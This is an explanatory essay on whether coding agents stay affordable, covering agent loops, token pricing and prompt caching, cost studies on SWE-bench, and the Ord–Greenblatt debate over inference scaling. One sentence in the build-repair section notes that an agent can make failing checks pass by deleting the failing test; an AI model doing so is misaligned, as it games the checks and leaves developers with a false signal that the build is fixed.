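# Will coding agents keep getting more useful at an affordable inference cost?

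## What coding agents do and what a run costs

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software repository, which holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. The model uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands, and it picks each next step based on the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Developers use agents to turn the discussion of a bug into a proposed code change, for example, or to repair a project that no longer passes its automatic checks.

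Agents have become much better at this work, but every run uses a lot of computing that the buyer must pay for. Whether agents keep getting more useful therefore depends on cost as well as skill. A model that can finish a week-long task has little commercial value if the attempt costs more than an engineer's weekly salary. The question also matters to AI companies, which hope to fund larger training runs with what customers spend on using the models.

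### Two kinds of work

An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a change, often followed by a discussion in which users and maintainers work out what is wrong. A pull request is a proposed code change, submitted for review before anyone merges it into the project. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies of systems that take an issue and a repository and return a patch. It splits the job into five functions: preparing the repository, finding the code responsible, repairing it, validating the patch and selecting among candidate patches. It also notes that a test that triggers the bug may not exist, so the agent often has to produce its own evidence of the bug.

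One such issue came from a user of Astropy, an astronomy library written in Python. Astropy has a wrapper that checks the physical units going in and out of a function, and it crashed on any constructor correctly declared to return nothing. The developers' own fix changed a single condition. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the same task, which took 31 rounds. The agent planned in the first round. At round 10 it read a test file and wrote a small script to reproduce the crash. It wrote a debugging script at round 17, ran the tests and wrote a verification script at round 23, ran tests again and deleted its temporary files at round 28, and summarised the fix at round 31. In ordinary use, a developer would then open a pull request with the patch. The buyer pays for all 31 rounds, although the reviewer sees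 only the patch.

In build repair, the agent starts with a failed build and tries to fix it. Most large projects automatically compile their code and run their tests whenever somebody proposes a change, and the build breaks when one of those checks fails. The cause may be outside the project. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, removed a module called distutils, and many projects that used it to compare version numbers broke when their checks moved to the new release. An agent given this failure reads the log, finds the import error and searches the repository for every other use of the missing module. It substitutes a library called packaging, adds that library to the project's dependencies and reruns the checks. A test that could not run before may now fail, because packaging rejects some oddly written version strings that distutils accepted. The agent repeats the process until every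 check passes. This gives it a clearer stopping point than it has when resolving an issue, although it can also get the checks to pass by deleting the failing test.

### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, gives the model tools, manages what goes into the prompt and limits the budget. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The loop runs as follows.

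1. The harness assembles a prompt. In Codex this contains standing instructions, a description of each tool, the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the developer's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which processes it as tokens (words or parts of words) and generates new tokens in reply. This step is inference.
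3. The reply contains either a final message to the developer or a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
4. If there is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends both the call and its output to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model and repeats the cycle until a reply arrives without a tool call.

A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model retains nothing between them, so the prompt must repeat whatever the model still needs from earlier steps, such as the contents of a file. Codex resends the whole history each time. OpenAI's servers could store the history instead, but Bolin explains that the Codex team avoids this to keep each request to the model self-contained, which also suits customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data.

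### How the bill arises

Providers charge per token, at one price for input and a higher one for output. Since every step sends the earlier context again, the buyer pays for the same text over and over. With *n* steps, a first call of *a* tokens and *d* more tokens at each later call, the total input is

*na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

and the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

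Suppose a run takes 40 steps. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, each later call sends 2,000 more than the last, and the model writes 500 tokens per step. The formula gives 400,000 + 1,560,000, or 1.96 million input tokens, and the output totals 20,000 tokens. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, which the company sells for long-running coding work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices the input costs $7.84 and the output $0.40, for a total of $8.24. The final prompt holds only 88,000 tokens, so the buyer has paid for each of them about 22 times on average.

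Prompt caching can avoid most of this cost. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can store the result of processing that part and reuse it. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the 88,000 new tokens cost $0.35, the 1,872,000 repeated tokens cost $0.75, and the output still costs $0.40, for a total of $1.50.

The actual rates move this figure a little in both directions. Anthropic charges 25% extra when a token first enters the cache, which would raise the cost of the run to $1.59. But cache reads on Opus 5.5 cost only a twentieth of the input price, compared with a tenth on most Anthropic models, and with both adjustments the run costs $1.21. In September 2026 OpenAI charged a tenth of the input price for cached input on GPT-6 Astra, then its top model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for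 cached input, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), so its cache reads also cost a twentieth of the input price. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists cache writes at $10 for its most capable model, and at these prices the 40-step run costs $2.43.

Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of sampling the model linear in the length of the conversation, where it would otherwise be quadratic. This is a statement about computation. The invoice keeps its quadratic term, because the provider charges for reading the stored history at every call, and the discount only makes that term smaller. The effect shows up when the same example runs for longer:

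| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost at Opus 5.5 cache rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.96 million | $8.24 | $1.21 |
| 80 | 7.12 million | $29.28 | $3.03 |
| 160 | 27.04 million | $109.76 | $8.58 |

Increasing a run from 40 to 160 steps makes it cost about thirteen times as much without caching and about seven times as much with it. With caching, cache reads make up 31% of the cost at 40 steps and 62% at 160.

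These totals assume that the cache never fails, which is optimistic. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposal for estimating the cost of software work done by agents, cites tests across three providers in which caching cut agents' bills by 41 to 80%, compared with 85% in the 40-step example. Bolin lists several ways to lose the cache: changing the available tools mid-conversation, switching models, or altering the permission settings or the working folder. An early version of Codex caused misses just by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so it expires during a six-minute test run. If that happens just before step 40 of the example, the harness has to store 86,000 tokens again for $0.43 instead of reading them for less than two cents, which adds a third to the bill. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, at twice the input price for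 each token written.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a threshold the 160-step run would cross at step 133. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for its larger models regardless of prompt length. Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the history grows past a set threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing the conversation with a much shorter version. This saves both space and money. If compaction brought the 160-step run's prompt back to 10,000 tokens after every 40 steps, the run would cost about $4.86 plus the cost of compaction, compared with $8.58 without it. However, the shorter version may omit something the agent needs later and has to look up again.

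The price per token also doesn't fully determine the price per task. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* says that the company's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones, so a newer model can cost more to run even if the price per token is unchanged.

### What real runs consume

Real runs vary far more than the example shows. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests attached, four times. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all 16,000 runs used the same harness, OpenHands, without human help. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about a coding problem.

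Input accounts for most of that. In an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, exploring the code took 30% of all rounds and fixing it took 34%, with the rest divided between setup, validation and closing up. Cache reads were the largest item in every phase, both in tokens and in dollars, even though an output token on that model costs 50 times as much as a cached one. (The paper puts the ratio at roughly 80, which fits its GPT-5 prices but not Anthropic's.) In the Astropy run, the cost of rereading the history rose gradually from round to round, and total cost spiked when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote long passages.

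Averaged over the study's 500 tasks, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A buyer budgeting for many tasks should use this figure rather than the study's most quoted one, a thirtyfold difference in tokens between two runs on the same task, which is an extreme. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while repeated viewing and editing of the same files increased sharply. A high cost is therefore not a sign of a good patch, though this comparison cannot prove that extra tokens are useless, since a run may become long because it has already gone wrong.

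Some models used tokens less efficiently than others. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Models ranked in the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that every model solved and on the 100 that none did. The unsolved tasks used more tokens than the ones every model solved, and the increase was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise when they can't solve a task and stop working on it.

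The cost of a run is hard to predict. Human judgement of difficulty helps only a little. The rank correlation between experts' time estimates and token use was 0.32, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under fifteen minutes. Bai and colleagues also asked each model to inspect the repository and estimate its own token use before starting work. The best correlation between estimate and outcome was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, and every model systematically guessed too low, especially on input tokens. Estimating cost less than 6% as much as doing the task for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as doing the task for the two oldest Claude models. The prompt for these estimates included a worked example. When the researchers removed it, most models failed to follow the instructions, and the correlations for the two that still complied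 fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

All eight models had successors by the end of 2026, so the absolute quantities will have changed. But context accumulates because of the loop, and newer models run in the same kind of loop.

### When an agent is worth trying first

El-Ramly divides the cost of an attempt into tokens, human oversight and infrastructure, though nobody has yet tested this model against project data. Infrastructure looks minor for ordinary runs, since Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent's session. Oversight is a larger cost because somebody has to read the code.

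Let *c* be the cost of the run, *v* the cost of reviewing the result, *p* the chance that the reviewer accepts it and *H* the full cost of having a human do the task. A team that tries the agent first always pays *c* and *v*. With probability 1 − *p* the reviewer rejects the change, and a human must then do the work anyway. The expected cost is

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Going straight to a human costs *H*. The agent is therefore worth trying first only if the expression above is smaller than *H*, which simplifies to

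*c* + *v* < *pH*.

In one example, a task would cost $120 for a human to do, and reviewing the agent's work costs $30. If half of the agent's changes are acceptable, *pH* is $60, so the agent saves money only if the run costs less than $30. A $1.50 run brings the expected total to $91.50 and saves $28.50. A $40 run brings it to $130, which is $10 more than using a human alone. If the acceptance rate drops to 0.2, *pH* is $24, which is less than the cost of review, so even a free run loses money.

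The same condition can be written in terms of the cost ratio, which is the agent's cost for a task divided by what a human would be paid for it. Dividing by *H* shows that the ratio must stay below *p* − *v*/*H*. In the example with even odds, the ceiling is 0.25. The $1.50 run has a ratio of about 0.01, and the $40 run has a ratio of 0.33, which is above the ceiling.

The uncertainty that Bai and colleagues measured hardly matters for a cheap run. A $1.50 job would still be worth trying at even odds if it cost ten times as much. The uncertainty matters a good deal for a job expected to cost $20, because an average bill of twice the estimate turns a gain into a loss, and the models' estimates do err on the low side. Hard tasks lower *p* and also raise *c*, since agents persist for a long time with problems they cannot solve.

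The formula assumes that a rejected attempt is worthless, although a human who takes over may find a script that reproduces the bug useful. It also assumes that bad changes take no longer to review than good ones, and that an accepted change is as good as the one a human would have written. It leaves out the cost of faults that the reviewer misses.

### From the single run to the wider question

The costs discussed so far are inference costs, which come from running a finished model on a task. Training cost is what the developer spends to produce the model. The developer pays it once and spreads it over all later use, so buyers pay for it only through the price of tokens. If a company kept 50 cents on each run after paying for the computing, it would need two billion runs to recover a training cost of one billion dollars. Larger training runs therefore need more paid use or a wider margin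 on each use, and buyers will provide either only while the condition above holds.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours, however long the model itself takes.

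Longer tasks raise *H*, which leaves room for a larger bill, but people disagree about whether the other terms grow faster. One view is that developers are getting agents to complete longer tasks by using more inference, so *c* climbs towards *H* as horizons extend. Another is that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly enough to keep agents affordable. A third is that inference is already the small term for most work, and the limits are how much human time review takes and what share of changes reviewers accept.

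## The view that longer tasks are being bought with more inference

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons, which by the end of 2025 had grown exponentially for seven years. METR wants its headline figures to show the best each model can do, so it lets the model keep using tokens until its results stop improving, and the cost does not affect the score. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that over the same seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Developers also found large savings, but he thinks the cost of the best performance may well have grown exponentially too.

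### Ord's hourly cost

Ord divides the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an "hourly" cost, measured in human working hours. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $30 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $15. If horizons and task costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with humans as before. If costs grow faster than horizons, each new frontier model costs more per hour on tasks at the limit of its abilities. Ord compares METR's trend in that case to Formula 1, because it would show what is possible rather than what is practical.

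Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent, with both axes on logarithmic scales. METR's total spending on each model can't be used to answer the question, because METR sometimes spends just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more.

If *T* is the horizon a model reaches at cost *C*, its hourly cost is *C*/*T*. On this chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. Ord finds the line that just touches each model's curve and calls the point of contact the sweet spot. This is the model's lowest hourly cost. Below the sweet spot, 1% more money buys more than 1% of extra task length. Above it, 1% more money buys less than that, so the hourly cost rises. (Ord also describes the sweet spot as the point where marginal returns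 begin to diminish. Strictly, they begin to diminish earlier, and at the sweet spot they have fallen to the level of the average return.)

The saturation point comes later, where the slope has fallen to a tenth and a buyer must pay 10% more to lengthen the task by 1%. Ord concedes that one tenth is an arbitrary marker for the start of the plateau, which is close to what METR's headline figures measure. The human line on the chart has no plateau, because hiring a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task. The best human rate is $120 an hour.

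The chart gave these figures when Ord wrote in December 2025:

| Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

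At these rates, a 45-minute task costs about $10 with GPT-5 and a two-hour task costs about $240, which is 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs $525 for work that a human would do for $180 and that the model fails half the time. Every model on the chart is cheaper than a human at its sweet spot, so the problem Ord describes concerns the top end of each curve.

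Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls the correlation at the sweet spots weak but clear. He finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses of agents will lag increasingly far behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledges that the chart covers only a few models. He also notes that some of its curves turn upwards at the end because some models wait until the last moment to answer, so they were still making progress while the curve looked flat. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older model, o1, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. He therefore warns against relying on the finding that those models cost as much as people. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap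 between OpenAI's models and the rest, but horizon and cost are still correlated. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line, although his question was about change over time.

Another problem with dividing the budget by the horizon is that it probably overstates hourly costs near the plateau. Each point on METR's curves is a spending limit that applies to every task, whereas the horizon summarises successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. A few expensive successes on four-hour tasks can raise a model's horizon from, say, an hour and a half to two hours, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for them. Dividing that limit by two hours treats money that only the longer tasks needed as part of the cost of a two-hour task. The size of the error may differ between models.

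### The returns to reinforcement learning

Ord's second argument is that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making longer output useful, which would explain why they use so many more tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems during training and receives a reward for the attempts that succeed. Developers used this to produce reasoning models such as o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. If Ord is right, buyers get the benefit only by paying for the longer output every time they use the model.

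He also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on the computing it uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains where his estimate comes from. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning and the other the effect of more inference. Roughly 100 times more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while roughly 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference would then take twice as many powers of ten, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. By the same rule, ten times more reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as three times more inference.

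Small differences in reading the charts change this estimate a lot. The quoted accuracies imply a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference and 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training. Using the resulting ratio of 0.55, instead of rounding it to a half, lowers the estimate from 10,000 times to about 4,300.

Poor returns matter less while reinforcement learning is a small part of the training bill. Suppose pre-training, the earlier phase in which the model learns from a large body of text, uses 1 unit of computing and reinforcement learning uses 0.1. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 1.1 units to 2, and doing so again raises it to 11. In a comment of 16 February 2026 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord estimated that developers had about one cheap tenfold increase left and could afford another after that. He expected a slight slowdown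 in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising partly because of higher spending on inference, since a benchmark that ignores cost may not show the problem.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, agrees with much of this, including that more inference is often a cheaper way than more reinforcement learning to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by making longer outputs productive. But it disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a handful of points without knowing the details behind them. He found the later o3 training curve and comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with his estimate, but all of this evidence comes from one company.

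Training methods have probably improved as well. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which one reinforcement learning recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, another training method, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise when this training was a small share of its costs, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. Doubling the slope on Ord's charts would make training as productive as inference and cut the 10,000-fold figure to 100. Ord's estimate is too fragile to support a forecast, but the objection does not refute the link between better training and longer outputs. Epoch AI also replies that the price of any given capability falls quickly, so the higher cost to buyers may not last.

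### Larger tasks and larger shares of the human price

Longer outputs do not by themselves make agents less affordable, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The bill can rise because the model is doing a job that would also have taken a human longer, or because it is using more computing relative to what a human would charge for the same job. Greenblatt calls only the second case "inference scaling."

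If a model completes one-hour tasks for $6 and a human charges $120, the model costs 5% as much as the human. If its successor completes eight-hour tasks for $48, the ratio is still 5%, because the human's charge also rises eightfold, to $960. Developers could repeat that improvement without bringing the agent's cost closer to the human's. If the successor instead needed $480 for an eight-hour task, the ratio would be 50%, and developers could not repeat that kind of improvement for long, because one more doubling of the ratio would make the agent as expensive as the human.

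Greenblatt expects each model's curve to start with a linear regime, in which doubling the budget roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, so the cost ratio stays constant. The curve then levels off, as each further increase in task length takes more inference than the last. He thinks a more capable model is usually a little cheaper at each length and, more importantly, stays in the linear regime for longer. On a plot of horizon against cost ratio, the curve would therefore shift mostly upward, with longer tasks completed at the same share of human cost. If the gains came from inference scaling instead, the new model would complete longer tasks than the old one only at a larger share of human cost.

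He says his graphs use invented data, so they illustrate his expectation but don't support it. He suspects that progress during 2025 mostly took the first form, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended in part on using far more inference relative to human cost. He also thinks that work which is easy to check may have a long middle stretch where, for instance, eight times the inference doubles the horizon, so the ratio of inference cost to human cost quadruples with each doubling. Ord's figures for GPT-5 between 45 minutes and two hours imply almost the same slope, so on that reading GPT-5 had already left the linear regime at those task lengths.

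The two men disagree mainly about whether the cost ratio has been rising, and less about concepts than their exchange suggests. Ord's hourly cost already allows for task length, and dividing it by $120 gives the cost ratio. Ord also says that costs rising in step with horizons would do no harm. His chart is weak evidence that the ratio has been rising, because it relies on estimated prices and uses spending limits.

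### What extra attempts buy in coding

The effect of extra inference on performance is easiest to see when the model and the task stay the same and only the amount of inference changes. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies more inference to the same model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 GitHub issues that Bai and colleagues used.

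1. The agent makes 16 independent attempts, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. The model condenses each attempt into a short summary of its hypotheses, progress and failures.
3. The model compares the summaries in pairs, voting eight times on each pair. The winners go through to the next round until four are left.
4. The agent makes 16 new attempts from a fresh start, with the four winning summaries in its prompt.
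5. A second tournament reduces the new attempts to a single patch.

The model has no access to the benchmark's tests when it chooses. With this system, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.9% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 4.3 and 12.3 points on the two benchmarks. Comparing summaries worked better than comparing full logs, which are long and full of irrelevant detail. Some of the gain came from more than picking the best attempt, since the second round solved a few tasks on which all 16 first attempts had failed.

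Each issue takes 32 attempts instead of one, plus 32 summaries and 216 votes. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a test of a code index for agents, measured an average cost of $1.15 to $1.32 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 on two similar benchmarks. If Kim and colleagues' attempts cost roughly the same, 32 would cost $37 to $42. On 100 issues, the 31 extra attempts per issue would cost $3,600 to $4,100 and solve 6.7 more issues, which is $530 to $610 per additional success. A single attempt at each issue would cost less than $2 per success. These estimates exclude the summaries and votes.

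The rule from the previous section shows when a buyer should pay for this. Suppose that a human would charge $120, that review costs $30, and that reviewers accept patches as often as the tests do. The expected total cost is about $66 if the buyer tries one attempt first, and $94 to $99 with the full system. Both are cheaper than going straight to a human, but the extra attempts lose about $30 on average, because raising the chance of avoiding a $120 job by 6.7 percentage points saves only $8. The extra attempts would pay for themselves on tasks for which a human would charge more than about $530 to $610, or four and a half to five hours of work, if the gain in accuracy were the same on tasks that long.

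*SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a way to make repeated attempts cheaper by reusing parts of earlier ones instead of starting each from scratch. On SWE-bench Verified, the method cut the cost of repeated attempts by up to 17.4% and raised the score. With a saving of that size, 32 attempts would still cost as much as about 26 at full price, so the number of attempts affects the total cost far more than the discount does.

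Letting the agent revise its answer within one run looks like better value. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, let models submit repeatedly on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software issues. The share of tasks solved rose by 14.4 points from the first submission to its peak, and three or four submissions were enough for 90% of that gain. The gain was 16.0 points when the agent was told whether each submission was correct, and 12.7 points when it wasn't. Even without that feedback, models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it.

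With every method, returns shrink as the token budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and compared each system with itself at different budgets. It used Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because if one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, and all the attempts are equally likely to be the best, the odds are ten to one that the best attempt belongs to that side.

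A single long session can beat that rate at first, because the agent builds on what it has learned. All the systems kept improving up to the largest budgets, but in the later part of the range each tenfold increase in budget brought a smaller gain than the last. Eventually the long session gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, and new sessions became the better use of money. The 400-point rate also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is best, which Kim and colleagues have to decide by voting in tournaments. A developer who relied on inference alone would thus face steeply rising costs for each further gain, as Ord fears. These experiments don't show how much of the progress from one model to the next came from using more inference.

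### Measurements that bear on the dispute

To settle the matter, someone would have to run successive models in the same harness on tasks near each model's horizon, then divide the total cost, including failed attempts, by what a human would charge. A ratio that rose with release date would support Ord, and a flat one would support Greenblatt. A quicker check, proposed by a reader of Greenblatt's post, is whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. Another approach is to cap spending at a fixed share of the human price and see whether horizons still grow as fast as they do without the cap.

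METR (2026) has since set out suitable definitions in a July 2026 review of capability metrics. "Human-relative cost" is the human's cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's, the inverse of the cost ratio. It remains usable even after agents outperform humans at every budget. A second metric, the expenditure saving, is the largest gap between what the agent spends and what a human would have to spend for the same result. METR also describes a weakness of measuring models at their plateau, as its time horizons do. A model that keeps improving with more money has no plateau to measure. Cost comparisons also have practical problems. The budget should include experiments as well as tokens, and an agent may work differently if it knows its budget.

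The review contains no new cost figures, but three days earlier METR (2026) had published a test in which agents sped up the training of a small language model. The agents stopped being better value than humans at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. The test covered only one optimisation problem, and there are no earlier measurements from which to judge a trend. For ordinary software tasks, estimates from METR's public run data put the cost ratio of successful runs near recent models' horizons at about 3%, with no upward trend across models. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, so the 3% figure could be too low, but the absence of a trend supports Greenblatt's view.

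In the AI Security Institute's study, McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models at the same token budget. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, with budgets of up to 30 million tokens per attempt. They separated progress into reach (how many tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many output tokens it needs). Most of the improvement came from reach and reliability. On both software benchmarks, the newer models also used somewhat fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve. The result was similar on just the tasks that every model had solved.

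A higher token limit improved scores only slightly on these coding benchmarks. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench. But on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from one million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points. Ord's account may therefore fit mathematics better than coding.

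Some evidence from coding also supports this view. The newer models' advantage tends to be greatest at large token budgets, and all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit. But the budgets were inexpensive. At Claude Opus 5.5's late-2026 prices, 30 million tokens would cost less than $10 if they were divided between cached input, new input and output as in the 160-step example. That is about 8% of the price of an hour of human work at Ord's rate.

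## The view that falling prices will keep agents affordable

Every model in Ord's comparison was a frontier model when it came out, so his figures show what a capability costs when it is new. Epoch AI replies that the price soon drops. Suppose the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model needs $50,000 of inference. If the price falls tenfold a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

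The wait would be much shorter for many tasks. The $480 job in the previous section had a cost ratio of 50%, twice the 25% ceiling in the earlier example with even odds. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the ratio drops below 25% in about four to five months.

### Why the same work gets cheaper

Developers can use large models to improve small ones through distillation. They collect the reasoning a frontier model writes while solving problems, then train a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so its tokens cost less to produce.

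Written advice can pass on some of the same experience without retraining. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts by twelve models at the same issues. The researchers looked for the point where two attempts diverged and turned the differences into short rules, such as reproducing the reported failure before editing the source code. They kept a rule only if the same behaviour appeared in at least two repositories, and gave the agent at most three rules per issue. With this advice, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, improved from 46.0% to 58.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The average attempt cost about one cent more.

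Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a little over fivefold a year, at the low end of the five- to tenfold range that Epoch AI gives as a very rough general trend.

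Shorter output can save a lot in coding too, depending on the provider's prices. Rereading the history cost the most in Bai and colleagues' Claude runs, but *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that output cost the most when Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran at low reasoning effort. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending, while cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the spending.

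Providers have also found cheaper ways to serve a model of a given size. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, whose parameters fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read them, whether it is writing the next token for one user or for several hundred. Serving many users together therefore produces more tokens per read, which lowers the cost of each token.

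Speculative decoding also gets more tokens from each reading. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of token generation. The overall gain is smaller, at 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up prompt processing.

The saving can be much larger when users want fast replies. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), which summarises tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a related technique in which the model itself predicts several tokens ahead. At 150 tokens per second per user, the technique cut the cost on one Nvidia system from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that users will accept speeds as low as roughly 35 tokens per second, so most agents don't need to run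 at 150 and would probably save less.

New chips add to these gains. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that Nvidia's GB300 performed 20 times as well as its older Hopper generation on a benchmark of how many active agents a system can support. This won't cut buyers' prices twentyfold, because the new hardware costs more and providers keep running their old chips.

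### Training that needs fewer attempts

Reinforcement learning encourages the longer outputs that worry Ord, but it can also reduce the inference needed to reach a given score. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 4,518 programming tasks in two different ways. In the standard method, GRPO, the model makes eight independent attempts at each issue and learns from comparing those that pass the tests with those that fail. FC-SWE adds a second attempt after each failure:

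1. The training system restores the repository to its original state.
2. It shows the model the failed patch and the output of the tests.
3. The model attempts the issue again from the beginning.
4. Each attempt earns a reward only for its own patch, so a later success does not reward the earlier mistake.

Liufu and colleagues then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, allowing up to eleven attempts per issue. The token counts include failed attempts:

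| Training | Solved at first attempt | Tokens per task to solve 50% | Tokens per task to solve 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 8.22 million | 13.57 million |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 4.39 million | 6.29 million |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 3.15 million | 5.08 million |

Either kind of reinforcement learning produced most of the saving. GRPO roughly halved the tokens needed, and FC-SWE saved a further 28% at the lower target and 19% at the higher one. The FC-SWE model did slightly better at the first attempt than a model from the same family without this training and with more than twice as many parameters, so buyers could also pay less per token by using the smaller model.

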